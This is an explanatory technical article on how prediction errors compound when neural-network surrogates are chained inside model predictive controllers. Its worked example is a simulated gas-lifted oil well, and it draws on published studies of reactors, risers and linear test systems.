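# Error accumulation in neural-network predictive control of oil wells and other critical infrastructure

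## How does a controller plan with a neural model of a plant?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of running industrial equipment by planning ahead with a mathematical model. Industry has used it since the 1970s. At regular intervals, the controller uses the model to predict how the equipment would respond to different sequences of future valve or pump settings. It picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome, applies only the first setting, and then plans again from new measurements. More recently, researchers have begun to replace the physical equations in the model with neural networks that imitate them. Such a network typically predicts the state of the equipment one short interval ahead. To predict further ahead, the controller feeds each prediction back into the network as the starting point for the next, so an error in one prediction affects all the later ones in the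 plan. This is called error accumulation, or compounding error. It matters in oil wells, pipelines and similar installations because the controller relies on these predictions to move valves and stay within pressure limits.

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. The term also covers the simulator that replaces the physical system in most published work on neural predictive control. A good result in such a study therefore shows that the controller works on the simulator's equations, but not that it would work on a real well.

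### A gas-lifted oil well

An oil reservoir's own pressure pushes fluid up a well, but that pressure falls as production goes on. Gas lift is a common way to keep an ageing well flowing. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Skip Connections for Modeling and Control* (Kittelsen, Antonelo and colleagues, 2024) uses gas lift as a test case, which is small enough to write down in full.

The well consists of two pipes, one inside the other. Oil rises through the inner pipe, the tubing. Operators inject high-pressure gas into the annulus, the ring-shaped space around the tubing. The gas enters the tubing through a one-way valve near the bottom and lightens the column of fluid above. In the paper's first example well, the tubing is 2,048 metres long, another 75 metres of well lie below the gas inlet, and the liquid has a density of 760 kilograms per cubic metre. Without gas, the column of liquid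 would exert a pressure of about 158 bar at the bottom. The reservoir pressure is 160 bar, so almost nothing would flow.

The controller has to hold the bottom-hole pressure, which is the pressure at the foot of the well, at a target. This pressure governs production because, in the model, inflow is proportional to the difference between reservoir pressure and bottom-hole pressure. At a bottom-hole pressure of 95 bar, where the paper's control tests begin, the reservoir delivers about 16 kilograms of fluid per second, and each further bar of reduction adds roughly a quarter of a kilogram per second. The controller adjusts two valves, the production choke at the top of the tubing and the gas-lift choke that admits gas to the annulus.

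Holding a steady pressure is harder than it sounds, because gas-lifted wells can start to oscillate. In "casing heading", gas builds up in the annulus, surges into the tubing, and leaves the annulus depleted, after which the build-up starts again. Jahanshahi, Skogestad and Hansen, in *Control structure design for stabilizing unstable gas-lift oil wells*, recommend active control of the production choke against it, and Kittelsen and colleagues took their well model from that work. It has three states, a state being a quantity whose present value the model needs in order to compute what happens next. They are the mass of gas in the annulus ($m_1$), the mass of gas in the tubing ($m_2$) and the mass of liquid in the tubing ($m_3$). Each changes at the rate of what flows in minus what flows out:

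$$\dot m_1 = w_{\text{gas in}} - w_{\text{inj}}, \qquad \dot m_2 = w_{\text{inj}} + w_{\text{gas, res}} - w_{\text{gas out}}, \qquad \dot m_3 = w_{\text{liq, res}} - w_{\text{liq out}}$$

Here $w_{\text{inj}}$ is the gas passing from annulus to tubing, and "res" marks flow from the reservoir. The other quantities in the model, including bottom-hole pressure, can be calculated algebraically from the three masses and the two valve openings.

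### One cycle of the controller

The controller in this example runs once a minute and looks 50 minutes ahead. That look-ahead, counted in steps, is the prediction horizon.

Each cycle starts from an estimate of the present state. No gauge measures any of the three masses directly, so in practice they must be inferred from pressures and flows. Bottom-hole pressure may also have to be estimated. *Soft Sensor for Bottom-Hole Pressure Estimation in Petroleum Wells* (2026) describes neural networks that do this from surface measurements and wellhead gauges when no downhole instrument is available. A plan's starting state can therefore contain an error before any prediction begins.

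From that starting point the controller solves an optimisation problem. Write $x_i$ for the three masses $i$ minutes from now, $u_i$ for the two valve openings over the minute that follows, $y_i$ for the bottom-hole pressure and $y^{\text{ref}}$ for its target. The problem is then to choose the valve openings that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,(y_i - y^{\text{ref}})^2 \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{N_u-1} r\,\lVert u_i - u_{i-1}\rVert^2$$

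subject to

$$x_0 = \text{measured state}, \qquad x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i), \qquad y_i = G(x_i, u_{i-1}), \qquad h(x_i, y_i, u_{i-1}) \le 0$$

The first sum penalises distance from the target pressure and the second penalises abrupt valve movements. The model $F$ predicts the next minute's state from the current state and valve openings, and $G$ converts masses into pressure. The last condition sets the limits, such as each valve's range, the available lift gas and the platform's gas-processing capacity. With a neural model, these limits also help keep the optimiser within the conditions covered by the training data. *A Comparison of Strategies to Embed Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Elorza Casas, Ricardez-Sandoval and Pulsipher, 2025) treats the bounds on states and inputs as critical for this reason.

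The controller in the gas-lift study needs a long horizon because the bottom-hole pressure reaches its target long before the masses in the well settle. Infinitely many combinations of masses and valve openings give the same pressure, so a controller with a short horizon could hold the pressure perfectly while the masses drifted towards a region where the model breaks down or the optimisation has no solution. Kittelsen and colleagues set $N = 50$, let the valves move only during the first $N_u = 45$ steps, and weighted pressure errors in the last five steps a hundred times more heavily than earlier ones. Cutting the horizon to ten steps would shorten the chain of predictions, but in this well it would also remove the part of the plan that keeps the masses in check.

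Once the solver has a plan, the controller applies the first pair of valve openings, holds them for a minute and discards the other 49 pairs. Some controllers blend the new setting with the old one to make the change smaller. Karacelik and Holden (2026), in *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control*, use 80% new and 20% old for a choke valve on a riser, the vertical pipe that carries oil and gas up to a platform. When the next measurement arrives, the solver computes a new plan, usually starting from the previous one shifted by one step.

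### Why engineers replace the equations with a network

The well's equations fit on two pages, so it may not be obvious why a controller would replace them with a neural network. A network trained to reproduce the behaviour of a model that takes more computation is called a surrogate, and the most common reason to use one is speed. The optimiser tries many input sequences in every cycle, and each needs its own prediction over the whole horizon. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (Johnson, Wohlgemuth and Lucia, 2025) recommends surrogates for crystallisers whose detailed models are too slow to optimise in real time. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate for a simulated pressurised-water nuclear reactor, planned 24 hours ahead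 in 144 ten-minute steps. The surrogate runs 100 to 500 times faster than the in-house solver. The method spends up to 5% of the computing time optimising on the surrogate, then uses the result as the initial guess for an optimisation on the full model, so an inaccurate network should do little harm beyond slowing the computation.

A controller can be slower with a neural network than with physical equations, even when the network predicts faster. Elorza Casas and colleagues tested this on three simulated chemical reactors. In the largest, one prediction took 0.0016 seconds with the network and 0.13 seconds with the equations. But an average control step took 16 seconds with the equations and about 2,000 seconds with the better of two ways of embedding the network in the optimiser. Physical equations tend to link each variable to only a few others, which optimisation software exploits when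 it computes derivatives, whereas the layers of a network link nearly every variable to every other. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of small systems, in which a surrogate cut solution times by 2.6% to 23.3%. A well with three states is a small system, so speed is a fairly weak reason to use a network there.

Smoothness is a better one. The model of flow through the production choke is

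$$w_{\text{out}} = K\,u\,\sqrt{\rho\,\max(P_{\text{top}} - P_0,\,0)}$$

where $K$ is a constant, $u$ the valve opening, $\rho$ the density of the mixture and $P_{\text{top}} - P_0$ the pressure drop across the valve. As the pressure drop shrinks to zero, the slope of the square root grows without bound. Below zero the maximum operator makes the flow constant, and the slope is zero. Solvers of the kind that MPC uses search by following slopes, and they assume functions that can be differentiated twice. A network with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear operation inside each neuron) satisfies that assumption everywhere.

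In the well study, Kittelsen and colleagues first used a network for the three masses and the original formulas for the bottom-hole pressure. The optimiser often crashed before completing a meaningful simulation, with no discernible pattern, and they think the square roots, logarithms and maximum operators were the likely cause. Replacing the formulas with a second small network solved the problem. The paper's comparison controller did run with the original equations, which it linearises again at every step. Karacelik and Holden found similar problems in a published riser model. It returned a liquid fraction of up to 1.6 at the top of the riser, where the physical maximum is 1, and its code stayed numerically stable only because of lower bounds on certain variables that the original publication did not mention.

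A formula that requires the square root of a negative number stops the calculation, which alerts the operator. A neural network avoids this interruption but also removes the warning, because it returns an ordinary-looking pressure even for an impossible combination of masses.

### Chaining one-step predictions

The network in the gas-lift study is a PINC (physics-informed neural nets for control), a type of surrogate trained to satisfy the plant's differential equations. It takes six numbers, namely the three masses, the two valve openings and a time, and returns the three masses at that time. With the time fixed at 60 seconds it becomes a one-step predictor, a function that maps the state now to the state one control interval later. This is the $F$ of the optimisation problem. Applied repeatedly, it gives

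$$\hat x_1 = F(x_0, u_0), \qquad \hat x_2 = F(\hat x_1, u_1), \qquad \dots, \qquad \hat x_{50} = F(\hat x_{49}, u_{49})$$

where the hats mark predictions. A long prediction made in this way is a rollout; Kittelsen and colleagues call it self-loop mode, and others call it free roll. Only $x_0$ comes from the plant. By the last step $F$ sits inside itself fifty deep, and each application adds a new error to whatever the earlier ones passed on. The pressure network $G$ stands outside the loop. It reads each predicted state once and nothing feeds its output back, so it inherits the accumulated error in the masses without adding to the chain.

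Some predictors take a window of past samples as input instead of a single state. The riser network takes the last 16 samples of outflow and valve opening, and its controller plans 40 steps ahead. The window keeps some measured outflows in the input for the first 16 steps, but from the seventeenth step on, every outflow value in it is a prediction.

### Two ways to put the chain into the solver

An optimiser can handle the chain in two ways. In single shooting, it treats only the valve openings as unknowns, 90 numbers in the gas-lift problem, and computes the states for each candidate by running the rollout from $x_0$. *Direct Transcription for Dynamic Optimization* (2020) explains that "shooting" means integrating forward from earlier time steps to later ones. The riser and reactor controllers both use single shooting. The other way is to treat the predicted states as unknowns too, which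 adds 150 numbers here, and to impose $x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i)$ as equality constraints that the solver has to satisfy by the time it finishes. Kittelsen and colleagues do this, and multiple shooting and collocation belong to the same family.

The choice between single and multiple shooting affects how easily the solver finds an answer. According to *FATROP* (2023), a paper on a solver for robot motion, multiple shooting converges better and can start from a guess that violates the dynamics. Single shooting generally needs stable dynamics to be practical, according to *Direct Transcription for Dynamic Optimization*.

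Multiple shooting does not affect the network's error. Substituting the first constraint, $x_1 = F(x_0, u_0)$, into the second, $x_2 = F(x_1, u_1)$, gives $x_2 = F(F(x_0, u_0), u_1)$, which is the rollout. The same substitution works all the way to step 50. The solver may pass through trajectories that break the constraints, but at the solution, up to its numerical tolerance, the predicted states are those that single shooting would compute from the same valve openings, with the same accumulated error. Sanchez, Murillo and colleagues (2017) write in *MPC for nonlinear systems* that multiple shooting prevents the growth of error from poor initial data. This refers to the numerical search, where a bad starting guess can spoil a long integration. Multiple shooting does not correct a model that is slightly wrong at every step.

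Experiments mostly agree with the algebra. Sanchez and colleagues obtained almost equal control inputs from multiple shooting and collocation on a simulated oscillator and a simulated chemical reactor, each with a model identical to the plant. In the reactor tests of Elorza Casas and colleagues, different ways of embedding the same network as constraints gave indistinguishable trajectories. Their simple shooting controller behaved differently. They attribute this to its numerically estimated derivatives, which probably led the search to other local minima, plans that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Two solvers can therefore arrive at different valve openings, and hence different predictions.

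### Tested over one step, used over dozens

Engineers usually judge such a network by its one-step error, the difference between the predicted and true next state when the prediction starts from a true state. Kittelsen and colleagues chose among candidate networks by their error on 100 random points, predicting 60 seconds ahead from each. They did not use longer rollouts for selection because these would soon have put negative numbers under the square roots, and they assumed that a network that predicts well from any starting state would also do well when fed its own output. They ran 50-step rollouts only on the finished network. The riser network was trained on 8-step rollouts, but its controller plans over 40 steps. The reactor surrogate, trained on full 144-step sequences, is the exception among these studies. In the others, the controller relies on predictions several times longer than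 those the network was trained or selected on. A small one-step error does not guarantee a small error after fifty steps, which also depends on how the plant and the network respond to a state that is already slightly wrong.

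## Why does a small prediction error grow when the prediction is fed back?

Suppose a network predicts a well's state one minute ahead with an error of at most 0.1% of the normal operating range. After fifty chained predictions, the error could be 1% of that range, 5%, or larger than the range itself. The result depends on whether one step of the dynamics pulls two nearby states closer together, keeps them the same distance apart, or pushes them further apart.

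### The recursion

Write $f$ for the plant, so that $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, and keep $F$ for the network. Both start from the same state and receive the same valve openings. The error after $k$ steps is $e_k = \lVert \hat x_k - x_k \rVert$, where the double bars turn the difference between two states into a single distance. One step later the error is

$$e_{k+1} = \lVert F(\hat x_k, u_k) - f(x_k, u_k) \rVert$$

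The network and the plant now differ in two ways. They are different functions, and they start from different states. To separate the two effects, add and subtract $f(\hat x_k, u_k)$, the state the plant would have reached from the predicted state. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

$$e_{k+1} \le \lVert F(\hat x_k, u_k) - f(\hat x_k, u_k) \rVert + \lVert f(\hat x_k, u_k) - f(x_k, u_k) \rVert$$

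The first term is the new one-step error. Call its upper limit $\varepsilon$. The second term contains no network at all. It compares the plant with itself, under the same valve openings, from two starting points that lie $e_k$ apart. The amplification factor $L$ is the most by which one step can stretch such a distance, so this term is at most $L e_k$. Together,

$$e_{k+1} \le \varepsilon + L e_k$$

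Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, then $e_2 \le \varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, then $e_3 \le \varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon$, and in general

$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

Each term in the sum is the error from one step of the chain. The newest error enters at its original size, and the oldest has passed through the dynamics $k-1$ times. For $L = 1$ the sum is $k\varepsilon$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026), a paper on learning to control robots, gives the same derivation.

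With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound comes to:

| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0093 | 0.0099 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.098 | 1.16 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive, and the total cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, here 0.01. At exactly 1 the errors add up. Above 1 they grow exponentially, and a more accurate network only delays the growth. At $L = 1.1$, halving $\varepsilon$ adds about seven steps before the bound reaches the same level. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) attributes the amplification to the recursive structure, not to the one-step error.

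The table also shows why short tests can mislead. The best and worst rows differ by a factor of about 2.5 after ten steps and by more than a hundred after fifty. An eight-step rollout, like those used to train the riser network, would barely distinguish a plant where the error stays manageable from one where it grows too large for the prediction to be useful.

So far we have assumed that the rollout starts from a perfect measurement. *SJEPA* (2026) includes a starting error $e_0$, which adds $L^k e_0$ to the bound. A starting error of 0.01, ten times the one-step error, is plausible for a well whose masses the controller has to infer. After fifty steps, it adds almost nothing at $L = 0.9$, 0.01 at $L = 1$, and 1.17 at $L = 1.1$, which is about as much as all fifty prediction errors add together.

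An error in the predicted states distorts the cost the controller computes for each candidate plan. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distortion is at most a constant times the rollout error, where the constant depends on how steeply the cost changes with the states. The gas-lift controller weights the last five steps heavily, and the predictions for those steps have had the longest time to accumulate error.

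### Plant or network: two versions of the bound

The derivation could have taken another detour, through $F(x_k, u_k)$, the network's prediction from the true state:

$$e_{k+1} \le \lVert F(\hat x_k, u_k) - F(x_k, u_k) \rVert + \lVert F(x_k, u_k) - f(x_k, u_k) \rVert \le L_F\, e_k + \varepsilon$$

Li and colleagues take this route. The result looks identical, but $L_F$ is now the network's amplification factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the network's error at true states. In the version that uses the plant's $L$, that limit has to hold at the predicted states, wherever the rollout goes.

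Validation measures the error at true states, so it can supply $\varepsilon$ only for the network version of the bound. Even there, a validation score is only a rough match for $\varepsilon$, because the bound needs the worst error along the trajectory and the score is usually an average over a sample. The sampled states may also differ from those a particular plan would lead the plant through.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived both versions in one proof, which also covers plants with random behaviour. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, both bounds are valid and one can use the smaller amplification factor. Suppose the plant is $f(x) = 0.9x$ and the network is $F(x) = 0.9x + 0.001\sin(200x)$. The network's one-step error never exceeds 0.001, but the sine term makes its slope vary between 0.7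 and 1.1. After fifty steps, the network version of the bound is therefore 1.16, while the plant version is less than 0.01.

Those ripples could still cause problems for an optimiser that follows slopes. Song and colleagues show that the slope of a rollout is a product of one-step slopes, one for each step between an input and the state it affects, so it can become very large or shrink towards zero over a long horizon. This is also why single shooting needs stable dynamics.

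### Leaving the training data

Both versions treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant. A real network's error is small near its training data but unknown elsewhere, and a rollout can move the network's inputs away from that data. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) describes this problem for a surrogate of an oil reservoir, trained on pairs of successive states from a simulator. Training minimises the average error over the simulator's states, but in a rollout the network receives states that it predicted itself. Where these differ from the simulator's states, the network is working outside its training distribution, and its error can be far larger than the training loss.

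*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) likewise points out that a training loss that starts each prediction from a true state never exposes the network to the shift that the network's own errors cause. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) distinguishes the conditional approximation error, which measures one-step accuracy at true states, from the out-of-distribution error, which measures how far the states that the model visits in the long run differ from those the real system visits. The behaviour of long rollouts depends on the out-of-distribution error.

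The recursion can absorb the effect with one more constant. Suppose the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ inside the region the data cover, and rises by at most $c$ for each unit of distance outside it. If the true state is still inside, the predicted state lies at most $e_k$ outside, and so

$$e_{k+1} \le (\varepsilon + c\,e_k) + L e_k = \varepsilon + (L + c)\,e_k$$

When predictions leave the range of the training data, the bound grows as if the amplification factor were larger. With $L = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, the bound after fifty steps is 1.16 instead of 0.01, even though the plant is stable.

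In experiments it is hard to tell whether old errors are growing or new ones are getting bigger. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports what looks like both, at different stages of a physics simulation in which a surrogate replaced part of the solver. In an early phase, the surrogate drifted into states that its training runs did not cover. In a later phase, the error in its radiation output grew roughly fortyfold over an eight-step rollout, which the paper attributes to the feedback loop. If each step added an error of the same size, existing errors would have to grow by a factor of about 1.44 per step to produce that increase. When the surrogate ran inside the solver, the simulation lasted 31 steps.

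Optimisation also increases the error, because a good controller steers the plant towards states that were not reached when the data were collected. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) reports an example from simulations of a fluid layer heated from below. The flow started as four rotating cells, which a trained controller merged into two, reducing the convection as intended. A surrogate model trained on random control inputs could not predict the two-cell flow, because random inputs almost never produce it. A second surrogate, trained on data from a controller as it improved, predicted the two-cell flow but did worse on the original four cells.

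For a well, a test on random valve movements therefore gives little information about the network's error near the operating point the optimiser selects. Even the network version of the bound fails there, because the well's true states lie outside the range of the data.

### Why the bound is often too high

The rollout error equals the bound when the plant is $f(x) = Lx$ and the network is $F(x) = Lx + \varepsilon$, because every one-step error has the same sign and each step multiplies the accumulated error by $L$. Asadi and colleagues note that the bound is tight for linear deterministic models. In most cases, the error is smaller than the bound.

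Errors can partly cancel, so their total can be smaller than the sum of their sizes. With $L = 1$, fifty independent random errors of typical size 0.001 would typically total about 0.007 instead of 0.05, because the typical total grows with the square root of the number of errors. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* treats random disturbances to the plant this way in its approximation, and cautions that the approximation becomes inaccurate where the dynamics strongly amplify or shrink differences. A deterministic network, however, makes the same error every time it sees the same state and input, so when a plan holds a well near one operating point, the errors are nearly identical from step to step and do not average out.

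The bound also assumes that the error grows at every step by the largest factor found anywhere. This can be too pessimistic for a gas-lifted well prone to casing heading. Near the well's unstable steady state, small differences grow, so $L$ exceeds 1. Once the well is oscillating, two trajectories may differ in the timing of their surges, but both stay within the same cycle. Because the masses in a pipe are limited, a bound of 1.16 on a scale where the whole operating range is 1 means only that the prediction may be worthless.

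The most important reason is subtler, and it also explains how errors can grow for a while in a plant that is stable. For a linear plant $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$, stability depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix $A$, which engineers call poles. If every pole is smaller than 1 in size, any difference between two trajectories eventually dies out. The amplification factor describes the worst single step, which is a different matter. Consider a matrix that Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, use as a test case:

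$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both poles are 0.9, but the 1 in the corner adds the full error in the second state to the first at every step. An initial error of 0.001 in the second state makes the first state's error grow to nearly 0.004 after nine or ten steps before it fades. If the network makes that same error at every step, the first state is off by about 0.097 after fifty steps, about ten times the error of a single state with $L = 0.9$. Something similar could happen in a well, where an error in the annulus gas becomes an error in the injected gas and then in the tubing contents.

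Here the formula greatly overestimates the error. The ordinary (Euclidean) amplification factor of this matrix is about 1.53, which gives a bound of around three million after fifty steps. Much of the overestimate comes from the choice of units. Measuring the second state in units ten times smaller leaves the plant, the network and the predictions unchanged, but lowers $L$ to about 0.95. The one-step error rises to 0.01 in the new units, and the bound becomes 0.19, which is within a factor of two of the real error. An $L$ above 1 in one set of units is therefore weak evidence of trouble, whereas a pole above 1 means amplification in any units.

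### Longer steps

If every step adds an error, one remedy is to take fewer steps. Shrivastava (2012), in *Modeling and Control of CSTR using Model based Neural Network Predictive Control*, recommended using the largest possible sampling time for a controller tested on a simulated chemical reactor, so that the same horizon needs fewer predictions.

Longer steps help only to a limited extent, because the plant has more time to amplify differences during each step. If the amplification over one minute is 1.1, over five minutes it is $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$. Over the full fifty minutes it is about 117 with either step length, so a starting error grows just as much. The benefit comes from adding fewer new errors. With ten five-minute steps instead of fifty one-minute steps, and the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.19.

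However, a five-minute prediction will rarely be as accurate as a one-minute prediction. In this example, the longer step lowers the error bound only if the network's five-minute error is below about 0.0061, the bound on five chained one-minute predictions. *Beyond Myopic World Models* gives the same condition for networks that predict a whole horizon at once. Longer steps also complicate control, because either each valve setting stays fixed for five minutes or the network has to take several settings as input.

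Noisy measurements are another reason to use longer steps. Over a very short interval, the plant moves so little that the change the network should learn can be smaller than the noise in the measurements at either end. A longer interval makes the change larger while the noise stays the same.

### Tests on systems with known poles

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested these ideas on simulated linear plants whose poles they could set. Each plant had three states and one input. Its state matrix had the chosen pole in all three diagonal entries, random numbers between −1 and 1 above the diagonal and zeros below. The inputs were random, and small random disturbances acted on the states. For each pole, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 100 trajectories and measured its rollout error on 100 others.

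The error followed the pattern that the recursion predicts. For clearly stable systems, it settled at a steady level within a short horizon instead of compounding, and that level was much the same for all poles below 0.25. Accuracy fell quickly as the pole approached 1, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of $L$, because changing the pole also changed the one-step learning problem. The average size of the next state in the training data was 0.03 at a pole of 0.5, 1.3 at 0.9, 201 at 1.0 and about 700,000 at 1.1. A network that has to cover such a range will probably make larger one-step errors, so $\varepsilon$ likely rose together with $L$.

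The level at which the error settled on the stable systems also needs careful interpretation. The random parts of the matrices differed from one trajectory to the next, so no single network could have learned the effect of the inputs. When the researchers removed that effect, the error fell about a hundredfold. On these systems, a "model" that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural network. Such a model has an amplification factor of zero, so its errors never compound, but it would be useless for control. An error curve that levels off may mean that the network's predictions no longer follow the plant and are close to the plant's average. Lambert and colleagues observe that, in most of their cases, the error levelled off when the predictions were already useless for control.

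Two further sweeps help separate the size of new errors from their growth. In the first, the researchers varied the amount of random noise. More noise raised the error, and in one range the error rose far more than the noise did, but the predictions did not diverge faster. Removing the noise entirely helped only a little, because most of the error came from the unlearnable inputs. In the recursion, noise affects $\varepsilon$ but not $L$.

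The other sweep increased the number of states from 3 to 9, 27 and 81 while every pole stayed at 0.5. The rollout error grew rapidly, even though the systems were equally stable judged by their poles. With more states, each new state is a sum of more terms, and the matrix can stretch a difference further before it decays. This is the same temporary growth as in the two-state example, on a larger scale. When the researchers capped the size of the matrix rows, larger systems had a somewhat higher error from the start, but it grew no faster.

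The choice of network mattered less than the system being predicted. On the linear systems, ten training trajectories gave nearly the same accuracy as a hundred, and changing the network's width or depth had little effect. On three simulated robots (a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm and a small drone), no type of model was best on all three. On the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, the prediction error oscillated but stayed bounded, because the true system stays within a limited region.

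The bound assumes that the plant and the network receive the same inputs. In one of the robot tests, the researchers instead computed each input from the predicted state, using the robot's control rule, and the error rose by about a factor of ten. Computing inputs this way also turns an error in the predicted state into an error in the input. MPC avoids this within a single plan if it fixes the sequence of valve openings in advance.

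Lambert and colleagues also tested prediction, with no controller acting on it, on recordings from two physical robots. The first was a 27-gram drone, whose flights lasted one to five seconds and mostly ended in a loss of control. The network predicted three angles from the motor voltages and was more accurate on data recorded at the lower of two control frequencies, which agrees with the argument about noise and longer steps. The second was a walking four-legged robot with 52 state variables, 60 input variables and only 3,800 data points. Both robots are fast machines with noisy sensors, unlike an oil well. The finding from the linear systems, that the plant's dynamics affect the error more than the details of the network do, is more transferable.

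### When part of the state is hidden

Later work added a condition to that result. Lambert and colleagues gave the network the full state of their linear systems. Somalwar and colleagues compared this case with one in which sensors measure only part of the state, again for stable linear plants.

They prove that when the full state is visible, an ordinary one-step model, rolled out, approaches the best achievable error faster as data accumulate than either a one-step model trained on a multi-step loss or a direct multi-step predictor. So feeding predictions back does not by itself make a model less accurate. When part of the state is hidden and the model uses only the latest measurement, the ordinary one-step model does worse than the other two, and more data does not help, because the remaining error comes from the missing information. Simulations of a nonlinear plant with two states, over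 horizons of 5 to 25 steps, gave the same rankings in both cases.

Suppose the plant has the matrix with two poles of 0.9 and a noisy sensor measures only the first state. The best one-step model of that measurement has a pole of 0.99, because the second state keeps pushing the first in the same direction for many steps, and a model without access to the second state represents this as slow decay. After a hundred steps, the plant's response to a disturbance has almost vanished (the largest entry of $A^{100}$ is 0.003), but the model's response is still at 37% of its starting value. The network's amplification factor can therefore be worse than the plant's even after unlimited training.

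The masses in a well are hidden states of this kind. A model that predicted the next bottom-hole pressure from only the current pressure and valve openings would be in the same position as the model with the pole of 0.99. The riser network's window of past samples supplies some of the missing information, because a series of outflows partly reveals states that a single reading does not.

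## How large does the error get in a simulated gas-lifted oil well?

Kittelsen and colleagues (2024), whose controller served as the worked example above, also measured how prediction error compounds. Across fifty chained predictions, the network's average error was roughly ten times its one-step error, and the predicted bottom-hole pressure was off by about 0.3 bar on average. Both figures come from a simulated well that ran on the same equations the researchers had used to train the network.

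### Training on equations instead of data

The network is a PINC, a design that Antonelo, Camponogara and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Physics-Informed Neural Nets for Control of Dynamical Systems*. It extends the physics-informed neural network, which takes a time as input and returns the state of a system at that time. An ordinary physics-informed network has no control input and must be retrained for each new starting state. Antonelo and colleagues added the starting state and the control input to the network's inputs and limited the time input to one control interval.

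Write $\dot x = \phi(x,u)$ for the plant's differential equations, and $F_t(x,u)$ for the network's prediction of the state $t$ seconds after state $x$, with the input $u$ held constant. The one-step predictor $F$ of the gas-lift controller is then $F_{60}$. Training minimises

$$\lambda_0\,\underset{x,\,u}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert F_0(x,u)-x\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\,\underset{t,\,x,\,u}{\text{mean}}\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial F_t(x,u)}{\partial t}-\phi\big(F_t(x,u),u\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

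where each mean runs over randomly drawn points and $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ balance the two terms. The first term is the initial-condition loss. At time zero nothing has happened yet, so the network should return the state it received. The second term is the equation residual, the difference between how fast the network's output changes and how fast the equations say it should change. Automatic differentiation supplies the time derivative. If both terms were zero everywhere, the network would solve the equations exactly for every starting state and input in the sampled range. Training therefore needs no recorded data and no simulated trajectories.

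A small residual does not guarantee an equally small one-step error, because the residual is an error in a rate of change. A rate error that keeps the same sign for sixty seconds adds up within a single step, much as one-step errors add up over a rollout. Both papers therefore also check the predicted state against a simulation using Runge-Kutta, a standard numerical method that advances the equations in small time steps.

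### Drift in the four-tank test

Antonelo and colleagues tested the design on two simulated plants. One was the Van der Pol oscillator, a smooth textbook system with two states. A rollout of twenty half-second steps matched the true trajectory so closely that the two curves overlapped. An ordinary physics-informed network, trained to cover the same ten seconds without chaining predictions, had only slightly lower error. The researchers attributed the difference to the small errors that accumulate in the rollout.

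The other plant had four water tanks and two pumps, with the upper two tanks draining into the lower two. The network predicted ten seconds at a time, and its predictions for the lower tanks visibly drifted from the simulation over longer periods. The researchers had expected this and argued that it mattered little, because their controller planned only five steps ahead and started each plan from the true state.

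The control results mostly support them. The root-mean-square tracking error was 0.811 with the network and 0.807 with a controller that used the plant's own equations, but the sum of absolute errors was 876 against 544, about 60% higher. Squaring emphasises the large errors just after each change of target, which no controller can avoid, whereas the absolute sum gives more weight to small errors that persist. The network's controller left a small steady offset in the tank levels, which probably explains the gap. Antonelo and colleagues suggest a correction based on the difference between measurement and prediction, but did not include one.

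They also tested plant-model mismatch by changing the strength of the two simulated pumps by up to 5% in 151 runs, without retraining the network. They judged the resulting tracking errors acceptable, but they expect the steady offset to grow with the mismatch.

The gas-lift controller plans fifty steps ahead, compared with five in the four-tank test, and it cannot easily use a shorter horizon. The reason drift was harmless in the four-tank test therefore applies much less to the well.

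### Adapting the network to the well

The original PINC did not work on the well equations. Kittelsen and colleagues give three reasons: the training signal from the equation residual was too weak, some formulas are undefined for negative numbers, and some terms are so nonlinear that they disturb training.

They strengthened the training signal with skip connections. In an ordinary network each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The modified network has two extra layers that compute vectors $U$ and $V$ directly from the inputs. Each hidden layer then computes its usual activations $Z$ and passes on

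$$A = (1-Z)\odot U + Z\odot V$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Every layer thus works with a mixture of two direct views of the inputs. In partly trained networks, this raised the average size of the gradients in the last hidden layer from 0.0002 to 2.55.

To measure the benefit of skip connections, the researchers trained ten networks with them and ten without. Three of each kind stopped early. Among the rest, skip connections reduced the mean squared validation error by 67% on average, so the typical one-step error fell by roughly 43%. The comparison covers only single steps and does not measure how much skip connections improved rollouts.

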